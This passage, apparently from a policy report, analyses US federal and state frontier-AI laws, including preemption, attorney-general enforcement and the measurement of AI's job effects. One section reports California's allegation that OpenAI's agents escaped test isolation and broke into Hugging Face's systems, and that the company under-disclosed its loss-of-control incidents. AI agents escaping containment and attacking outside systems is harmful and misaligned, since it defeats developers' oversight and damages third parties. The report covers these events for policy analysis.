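Many state attorneys general later run for higher office, as Blumenthal and Hawley did. A case against a famous AI company attracts more attention than one about a late form. Lemos and Young's *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* describes how state lawsuits over national policy became more partisan under Presidents Obama and Trump, with Republican states challenging Obama's policies and Democratic states challenging Trump's.

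Those lawsuits challenged the federal government itself, but attorneys general have often agreed across party lines about technology companies. In November 2026, a bipartisan group of 45 urged Congress to pass the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Jeter, 2026, *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online*). When the House considered barring states from regulating AI in 2025, 40 attorneys general objected, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia (KSL, *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*).

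The agreement has limits. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, only two of them Republicans, objected when the Federal Communications Commission moved to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Enforcement against AI companies on good terms with the President may well come mostly from the other party's states. Elections can also change a state's priorities quickly. WilmerHale advised companies after the 2026 midterms to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

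Lemos and Young reply that critics should compare states with the alternatives. American law already relies on class action lawyers and campaign groups to enforce public rules, and an attorney general at least answers to voters and works within a government with its own checks and balances. They concede that some state lawsuits worsen polarisation, but think this is sometimes worth accepting. For a law on catastrophic risk, having a politically ambitious prosecutor may be better than having none, as long as a judge still decides the case.

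Few attorneys general employ anyone who could test a frontier model, but most of the violations a state could pursue under the FRONTIER Act are simple to prove. A lawyer can establish that a company reported a theft 27 days late without knowing how the model works. It is much harder to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, but the bill doesn't directly require adequate safeguards, so the question may never reach a state court. If Congress added that requirement, states would need their own experts or have to rely on the IVO's.

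Attorneys general often hire private law firms for large cases, as Texas did against Meta. Some of these firms work for a share of the winnings. If a firm took 20% of the $27 million fine for Cedar's late report, it would earn $5.4 million. That would give it a reason to push for the largest payment even when a court order to fix the problem would do the public more good. But this arrangement could also let a small state sue a company like Cedar without risking its own budget. California's Supreme Court allowed such arrangements in 2010 for some civil cases, as long as government lawyers stay in control.

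Confidentiality is the bigger concern with AI. A private firm working for Ohio might read Cedar's unredacted assessment while also representing one of Cedar's competitors, or people who are suing Cedar for damages. A 2008 product safety law restricts how a state's private lawyers may use privileged information from the state's case in related private lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention outside lawyers, but it could apply a similar rule to everything a state receives by opting in.

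### Working together

Federal and state officials often cooperate without any rule that makes one side wait. In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general brought a joint COPPA case against Google and its subsidiary YouTube, which had collected data on children to target advertising. Google settled for $170 million, paying $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York.

When states investigate a company together, a few usually lead on behalf of a larger group, sign agreements that let them share documents without giving up legal confidentiality, and negotiate one settlement that the others can join. The company deals with one team of lawyers, and a state with only two consumer protection lawyers can take part in a case it could not bring alone. But a group of 40 states can take years to agree. The states settled with Anthem more than five years after the company announced its data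 breach.

The FTC can already share confidential investigation files with state officials who promise to keep them secret and use them only for law enforcement. The Under Secretary could require a similar promise from states that opt in. States might also pool money for technical help. If 30 states each paid $100,000 a year, they could use the $3 million to hire seven experts at $400,000 each, who would read incident reports for all 30 states and testify when a case went to court.

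A joint lawsuit like the YouTube case seems possible under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill restricts only a state that files before or after the federal government. If Ohio and the US Attorney General filed one complaint together, neither rule would apply. A state that wanted to join a week later would need the judge's permission, because the bill gives the federal government a right to intervene in state cases but gives states no right to intervene in federal ones. A matching right would let states see the evidence and object to a weak settlement, and it would make the pause much easier for them to accept.

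## Whether federal rules would displace state AI laws

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California's attorney general could sue an AI company for breaking the federal rules on incident reports, but probably couldn't enforce California's own rules on the same subject. The sponsors want state officials to help enforce a single national standard, while critics want states to remain free to set stricter rules.

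### One deadline, two kinds of federal law

Suppose a state requires developers to report the theft of a model's files within 24 hours, and federal law allows 72. Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, discovers a theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

If the federal law is a floor, the state rule still applies. Cedar must tell the state by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and would probably send both the same report on Tuesday. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state can't enforce its 24-hour rule, and Cedar can wait until Thursday. A state that had signed up to enforce the federal law could still sue Cedar for missing Thursday's deadline.

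If the state allows 15 days, Cedar must report by Thursday under either kind of federal law, because no state can excuse a company from a federal duty. Whether the federal law is a floor or a ceiling therefore matters only where a state's rule is stricter than the federal one.

If Congress doesn't specify whether federal rules displace state laws, the courts have to decide. They usually ask whether a company can obey both rules, and whether the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Cedar can obey both by reporting on Tuesday, so the state's 24-hour rule would probably survive. Drafters who want to prevent states from setting stricter rules have to write that into the bill.

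### How far the three state laws differ

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by early June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum described it as awaiting signature. In July, the Office of Representative Trahan listed SB 315 as a state statute, along with the California and New York laws.

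All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most duties on companies with revenue above about $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
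| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Filing on ownership | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act's daily fine makes it harsher than the state laws on long violations. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million under the federal bill, but only $1 million in California if a court counted the failure as a single violation. For several violations on one day, the state laws could be as harsh or harsher.

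Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty, but developers would report to the Under Secretary and to the states that had signed up.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI from US states, Europe and industry. All nine require companies to assess risks, reduce them, and publish a safety framework. The stricter state proposals have mostly failed. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes that requirement.

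A company can currently satisfy all three state laws by following the strictest rule on each point. It would report incidents within 72 hours (24 if lives were in imminent danger), file its ownership details and hire an auditor, which is likely to be the only large expense.

SB 53 is also fairly easy to satisfy. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law basically lets a company adopt whatever safety plan it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

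### Why the Illinois audit matters

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and California added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but both states dropped it before their bills became law. Developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement, so its law is the closest state equivalent to the federal audits.

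Illinois doesn't license the auditors, so a company could hire a lenient one without needing a regulator's approval. For Cedar, the FRONTIER Act would be stricter because it adds a licensed private auditor who judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

A smaller company might face less scrutiny. Suppose a developer called Elm has trained a frontier model, earns $700 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois would treat it as a large developer and require an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, Elm's spending would fall short of the $1 billion needed for the large tier. It would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents, but it would no longer have to have a safety framework or undergo an audit.

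Birch, the invented company in the federal large tier, by contrast earned $600 million over three years, or $200 million a year. That is enough for the FRONTIER Act to require an audit, but too little for Illinois to require one. Congress could cover both companies by requiring the federal audit for any developer that meets either the federal or the state test.

### The moratorium that failed

In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. A proposed ten-year moratorium, part of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have barred states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to build or use. The moratorium could have stopped enforcement of New York City's hiring audit requirement and any state law on catastrophic risk.

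Senators tried a five-year compromise, which also failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then forced a vote on the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it.

Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But the result made it hard to argue that Congress would displace state laws and offer nothing in return. Later proposals have all included some federal rules.

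### The executive order and its task force

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the US Attorney General dated 9 January, set up a group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Commerce Department was due to list "onerous" state laws for the task force by 11 March. The order also directed Commerce to withhold some money from states with such laws. The money comes from a $42.5 billion programme to extend broadband, according to Broadband Breakfast.

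The memo gives the task force three kinds of argument, and none looks especially strong against SB 53 or its counterparts:

- **Interstate commerce.** States may not favour their own businesses or place clearly excessive burdens on trade with other states. SB 53 treats companies inside and outside California alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold there, even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.
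- **Existing federal regulations.** A federal regulation can displace a state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. But no federal regulation yet requires frontier developers to publish frameworks or report incidents, so there is little for the state laws to conflict with.
- **Other legal grounds.** These include free speech, which might help a company challenge a duty to publish opinions about disputed risks but would be less useful against a duty to report a theft.

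The task force's best-known case concerns a different kind of law, Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination", which covered automated decisions in areas such as employment. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado's was the only state AI law that the executive order mentioned specifically, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

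The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI discrimination law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate by race, sex and religion, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. That argument would have little bearing on a rule about stolen model files, even if a court accepted it.

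No court appears to have ruled on the task force's arguments yet. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI agreed not to ask the court to block the law temporarily until Colorado finished writing its regulations, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided on that request. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the state then repealed the law, although a federal proposal in July still singled it out. The regulations that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August presumably implement the law that replaced it. Colorado had already postponed the original law once before the lawsuit, so it's hard to tell how much the task force influenced the repeal.

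In a separate case that xAI brought on its own, a federal judge refused on 4 September to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", meaning software that generates realistic intimate images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay in suing, which it did about three months after the law passed. xAI has appealed. The ruling is a modest success for Minnesota, but it reveals little about how courts will treat frontier AI laws.

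The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026, this one to coordinate civil and criminal cases over the misuse of AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The threat of lawsuits hasn't stopped states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so, six months after the President warned them not to. Illinois passed SB 315 during that period.

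### From "development" to three subjects

The White House sent Congress its own recommendations in March 2026. According to CSIS, the White House wanted a light-touch national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

The Great American AI Act draft of June was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people deployed and used AI, and applied general laws to AI companies.

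The draft would have displaced more than the three frontier laws. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. The document described the frontier laws as "federalized" instead of preempted, but the draft would have displaced both groups in the same way.

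Demand Progress doubted that anyone could separate development from deployment in lending, and the Future of Privacy Forum saw a similar problem with chatbots. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but federal rules might bar it from regulating how the company trains or tests the model beforehand.

The new federal duties and the bar on state laws would both have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress failed to renew them, California could presumably have started enforcing SB 53 again, provided it had kept the law on its books. The time limit would have limited the damage from a bad federal law, but companies might have had to change their systems twice in three years.

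Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, doesn't depend on the word "development". The Office of Representative Trahan explains that it would stop states and local governments from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of frontier AI:

- transparency about catastrophic risk
- third-party auditing and independent verification
- incident reporting

The sponsors evidently mean to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, since the office describes them as the clause's targets. But the word "new" might suggest that laws already in force would survive. Congress should make clear in the bill whether they would, because a company could otherwise spend years in court arguing that California's existing duties had lapsed.

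The section preserves general laws, state rules on people who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on what AI a state government buys and uses. A state could still ban its police from using facial recognition, and New York City could still require employers to audit hiring software. California could probably also keep its law on training data, since that law isn't about catastrophic risk.

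The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois may survive as well, because protecting an employee from dismissal is different from requiring an audit or a report. That would matter because the FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers.

Some stricter state laws might survive too. Under the sponsor's description, a state couldn't require Cedar to report a theft within 24 hours, but it might still require a shutdown switch like the one in SB 1047, because a switch is not an audit, a publication or a report. Cedar would argue that Congress meant federal law alone to govern the whole subject, and a court might agree. Leaving room for such state laws is a large gap if the sponsors want one national standard for catastrophic risk. If they want to displace only duplicate paperwork, they should say that states may still set safety standards.

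The July bill is narrower than the June draft, but its bar on state laws could last longer. The sponsor's summary gives no end date.

### What states could do with general laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every kind of business. The case concerns an attack in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

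The state alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and says it is adding monitoring and stricter limits on internet access.

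The fines California is seeking are small, at $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would leave both of these laws in place, so companies still wouldn't have completely uniform rules. A court order on how OpenAI must isolate its test systems would regulate development about as directly as a new statute could.

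General laws are a poor substitute for regular reports, though. The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding details of incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A state usually has to suspect something before it issues a subpoena. If California lost its reporting rules, it would need to sign up for the federal reports to learn about incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed.

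### Proposals that keep stronger state laws

The SAFE AI Act outline and Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would both keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules, making the federal rules a minimum standard.

Which law is "stronger" is easy to judge for deadlines but harder for audits. Illinois requires an audit of Elm but doesn't license the auditor, while the FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors who judge Cedar's safeguards but requires no audit of Elm. A judge would have no obvious way to decide which set of rules is stronger overall. Congress could avoid the problem by preserving any state requirement that a company can meet while also obeying federal law.

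By contrast, the Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the draft would override only frontier laws or also state rules on hiring and chatbots. But they would offer more federal protection in return than the House sponsors, including a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

### The case for one national rule

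The executive order argues that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and that this is especially hard on start-ups. Ripon Advance reported that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork. The industry group NetChoice supported the general aim of the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

The start-up argument is weak for the frontier laws. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and those that can have fairly light duties until their revenue passes the state thresholds. The argument is stronger for state laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which can apply to a small company selling an ordinary product. But section 9 would leave most of those laws in place and displace the frontier laws, which are the most alike and affect the fewest companies.

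Developers have a better argument about the future. Suppose 20 states copied the Illinois audit, each required its own auditor, and each audit cost $2 million. Elm, which earns enough for the Illinois rule to apply, would pay $40 million a year, or about 15% of its annual spending on AI, for 20 teams to read much the same records. The audits would also take up the time of auditors, who are already scarce. Michigan is considering a bill that would require an audit, and Massachusetts is considering a frontier bill that would leave audits optional.

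A developer also can't easily train a separate model for each state. If California required a particular safeguard in training, people in every other state would probably get it too, even where legislators had rejected the idea. Texans have no vote for California's legislature, but they help elect the Congress that would set a federal rule. Federal officials can also use classified intelligence about weapons, which most state regulators can't access.

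### The case for leaving states free

States have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not. If Congress had adopted the ten-year moratorium in 2025, neither state nor federal law would have imposed binding frontier AI duties on companies. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in June that state lawmakers had long served as a backstop on technology while Congress stalled, and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

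Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed the June draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Worker and consumer groups objected that preemption would take away tools that states were already using. That objection applied better to the moratorium, which covered hiring systems, than it does to section 9, which does not affect rules on how those systems are used. State attorneys general of both parties had also opposed the moratorium.

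States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them, which is why CSIS calls them test beds. The changes between the two House texts support this. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does. The July bill cut this to 72 hours, the limit in New York and Illinois. It also added the ownership filings that those two states require and expanded the list of incidents to include deception by a model, which the state laws already covered. If Congress had set a ceiling on state rules in 2025, it would have had fewer working examples to copy.

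The hardest objection for supporters of the FRONTIER Act to answer is that it could end state audits before federal ones begin. Congress can displace a state law on the day it passes a bill, but the federal replacement needs regulations, staff and auditors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and very large developers wouldn't need a licensed auditor until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If section 9 applied from the first day, Illinois would have to stop requiring audits months or years before the federal requirement took effect.

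Congress could deal with this and still keep a national standard. It could let Illinois enforce its audit rule against each company until that company completes its first federal audit. For reports, it could borrow from SB 53, which lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Cedar would then file one report within 72 hours, and California's 15-day rule would apply again if the federal government stopped requiring reports.

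## How the body would monitor effects on jobs and the economy

The 2023 framework would have the oversight body report on the economic impacts of AI, "such as effects on employment", but Senator Blumenthal's office didn't specify what data the body would use. The FRONTIER Act omits this duty. The June draft had a title on the workforce, which the sponsors left out of the July bill.

To report on employment, the body would need to know which employers use AI and for what, whom they hire and lose, and how many of those changes would have happened without AI. It could learn the first from surveys and much of the second from payroll records. The third is much harder to determine, because any estimate depends on a guess about what employers would otherwise have done.

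### Why one company can't give a single figure

Suppose that Hazel, an invented insurance company, buys AI tools for handling claims. Over the next year demand for insurance falls, interest rates rise, and Hazel cuts 1,000 jobs. Suppose too that we somehow knew how many jobs it would have cut in other circumstances:

| | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Steady demand and interest rates | 0 | 0 |
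| Falling demand and higher rates | 600 | 1,000 |

Hazel cut 1,000 jobs during the downturn, and would have cut 600 without the AI tools. Without the downturn, it would have kept all 1,000 people, because it would have used the time the tools saved to serve more customers. By this reasoning, AI caused 400 of the cuts and the downturn caused all 1,000. These add up to more than the total because 400 of the cuts would not have happened without both.

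So the share of the cuts "due to AI" has no single correct value, even with perfect information. But Hazel's managers know only the figure in the bottom right corner and would have to guess the other three.

A company may also lay people off to pay for AI. If Hazel closed its marketing department to fund a new data centre, those employees would lose their jobs because of AI, even though it hadn't taken over any of their work.

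### Quarterly reports from employers

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced with Mark Warner, would ask employers for such figures anyway. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would have 180 days to write rules on which private companies must also report. Each report would cover the number of:

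- people laid off, where this was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work
- people hired, where this was substantially due to the employer adopting AI
- jobs that someone held in the previous quarter and that the employer has decided not to fill because of AI
- people the employer is retraining because of AI

The department could also ask for other information. It would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of each quarter's end, and an analysis of the net effect every six months. If Hazel were publicly traded and made its cuts in May, it would have to report by 30 July, and the public would see the figures by 29 August. Monthly job statistics come out sooner, but they don't include employers' reasons for cutting jobs.

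Warner said the bill would give "a clear picture of AI's impact on the workforce" (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). That seems optimistic. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so Hazel could defend reporting 1,000 layoffs, 400 or perhaps none. The people it laid off to pay for a data centre wouldn't count, because AI didn't take over their work. The bill also has no penalty for filing a false report or failing to report.

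The reports would omit jobs that employers planned but never created. If AI led Hazel to drop a plan for 200 graduate posts, none of the four counts would include them. Employers would have to give industry codes but not occupations, so a reader could learn that insurers had cut 5,000 jobs but not whether those jobs belonged to claims handlers or programmers.

In June, representatives from both parties introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026). Hawley had warned that AI was already replacing workers. The House bill's lead sponsor, the Nevada Democrat Steven Horsford, said in the Office of Congressman Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) that too many companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out". If both are right, employers could report too few AI-related job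 losses in some cases and too many in others, and adding up their reports would not reveal the size of these errors.

### The box that nobody ticked

New York has tried asking employers whether they laid people off because of AI. Federal law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 people at one site. New York's law sets these thresholds at 50 workers and a layoff of 25 people or a third of a site's workforce, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

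In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to its form, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it has to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reported. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that there were still no notices citing AI in December 2026.

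If the 160 companies are typical, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of employers would tick the box. But this is an estimate of how many would admit to replacing people with AI, and the number who do so could be much higher.

Employers give a very different account in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts by the reason employers give. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

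These figures are less contradictory than they look, because Challenger covers the whole country and a few very large employers can account for much of its total. But incentives probably explain part of the difference. A chief executive who tells investors that AI has replaced 1,000 people sounds more modern and efficient than one who blames weak sales. An employer that reports the same thing on a state form gains nothing and may attract reporters and union organisers. The form may therefore understate job losses from AI, and the announcements may overstate them.

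Even the higher figure is small next to ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the cuts Challenger attributes to AI are less than 1% of the total.

Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Guidance would help, but layoffs too small to require a notice would still go unreported. An employer with 200 workers at each of 50 New York sites could cut 20 jobs at every site, 1,000 in total, without having to file a notice.

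Other states are copying the idea. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose in layoff notices when AI or other automation is a cause, and the state will publish quarterly totals. The law leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Connecticut has passed a similar requirement.

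New York's legislature went further in June, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The reports would pick up changes that happen without a mass layoff. The bill's supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

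### What employers say in confidence

The best regular source on AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every 12 weeks, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share was about 41% among businesses with at least 250 employees.

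The Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced employment, and 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier.

These answers are confidential, so firms have less reason to slant them than they do on a public form. But the share of firms that added or cut jobs because of AI doesn't show the net change in jobs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 firms, 23 each add one person because of AI and 20 each cut 50. More firms have grown than shrunk, but together they have lost 977 jobs. Tabarrok notes that giving larger firms more weight barely changes the results, which is reassuring, but the weighted results still don't show how many jobs each firm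 added or cut.

The survey does show AI taking over more work. About 10% of the firms that use AI said it performed a task that an employee used to do. Within that group, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Employment may not have fallen yet because people moved to other tasks, or because employers take time to reorganise.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years, but the executives expected it to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three. A cut of that size across the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States would be nearly a million jobs. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment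 at their firms by 0.5%.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can compare jobs that AI could do with jobs that it couldn't, which avoids asking about motives. Economists call a job "exposed" if AI could speed up many of its tasks. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had weakened in highly exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations kept growing.

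Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. For 21 states, they compared employment in the last quarter of 2025 with its average over the year to September 2022, for workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44. Converted to percentages, their estimates come to roughly:

| | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
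|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35 to 44 | +2% | +7% |

Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 20% relative to other industries (0.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 0.80). For older workers, the relative fall was about 5% (1.02 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.95). Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.84, so young workers' employment in exposed industries was about 16% lower than one would expect from the other three groups.

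This method removes the effect of anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a larger number of graduates, and of anything that changes employment in the exposed industries as a group by the same proportion at all ages. It doesn't fully remove the effect of a slump in a single exposed industry if that industry employs a larger share of the group's young workers than of its older ones. It also can't remove the effect of something that hits young workers in exposed industries hardest. For example, when interest rates rise, a software company may stop recruiting graduates but keep its experienced staff. That would produce the same pattern without any AI, and Meng and Chen couldn't rule it out.

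They also applied the method to earlier downturns and found an equivalent gap of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Generative AI can't have caused either gap. In those earlier periods, however, employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups, while recently it seems to have held up among older workers. That is consistent with AI doing the work of beginners, though the estimate for older workers is imprecise.

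A second source, a monthly household survey up to September 2026, gives weaker results. The gap was about 12%, but it shrank to about 2% and became statistically indistinguishable from zero when Meng and Chen gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month. They conclude that the youngest workers probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that the data can't show whether AI is the reason.

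The comparison can also exaggerate losses. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 100 move from the first group to the second. Exposed employment falls by 10% and other employment rises by 10%, so the ratio of exposed to other employment falls by 18%, although nobody is out of work. The people who moved may have taken a pay cut, but that calls for a different policy than unemployment does.

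Studies that observe which firms adopt AI give better evidence of whether AI causes changes in employment, but their results conflict. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopt AI, another that found no such effect on early careers in Denmark, and a third that linked a coding assistant to more hiring of junior software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that adopt AI tend to be younger and more productive than other firms, so they might have hired more people anyway.

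On this evidence, an oversight body reporting today could say that AI has had little measurable effect on total employment, and that young people may be finding it harder to enter some occupations. It couldn't responsibly estimate how many jobs AI has destroyed.

### What AI developers can see

AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, which no government survey records. Anthropic uses Claude conversations to estimate how much of each occupation's work already involves Claude. Meng and Chen explain that the measure counts a task only if AI could in theory do it much faster and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does entirely get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half.

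For example, suppose bookkeepers spend 30% of their time on tasks that Claude users hand over completely, 20% on tasks where Claude helps, and the rest on tasks with little recorded use. The occupation's score is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

The score comes from recorded use. Anthropic can't tell from a conversation whether the user was a bookkeeper, or whether a bookkeeper's employer later cut staff, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of bookkeepers will lose their jobs.

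The results also depend on which customers a developer looks at. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that businesses handed over whole tasks in about three-quarters of their use of its programming interface, compared with about half of the use in its chat app. A developer that published only the chat figure would make its product look much less like a replacement for workers. Customers who switched to a rival would also disappear from the developer's data, even if their use of AI had grown.

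Pooling data from several developers would fix some of this. Under section 246 of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Labor Department would have invited developers and companies that use AI to share anonymised data voluntarily. It could have used the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. Participants could have appeared on a public list, which is a fairly small incentive to share valuable information.

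Publishing only totals doesn't always keep each company's figures confidential. If only two developers sold coding tools to banks and the department published the banks' total use, each developer could subtract its own figure and learn its rival's. Statistical agencies normally withhold such totals. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, some of the most interesting figures might never be published.

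### The workforce title and Warner's fund

The rest of the June draft's workforce title dealt mostly with measurement. It would have authorised about $54 million through 2030 for labour data, forecasts and studies. Its main provisions were:

- a research hub in the Labor Department, with no new money of its own, for four years
- up to 20 AI and data experts for the department, on special appointments
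- better questions about AI in five federal surveys, including the Census Bureau's business survey
- a pilot project to track which occupations workers move between, for at least 15 occupations
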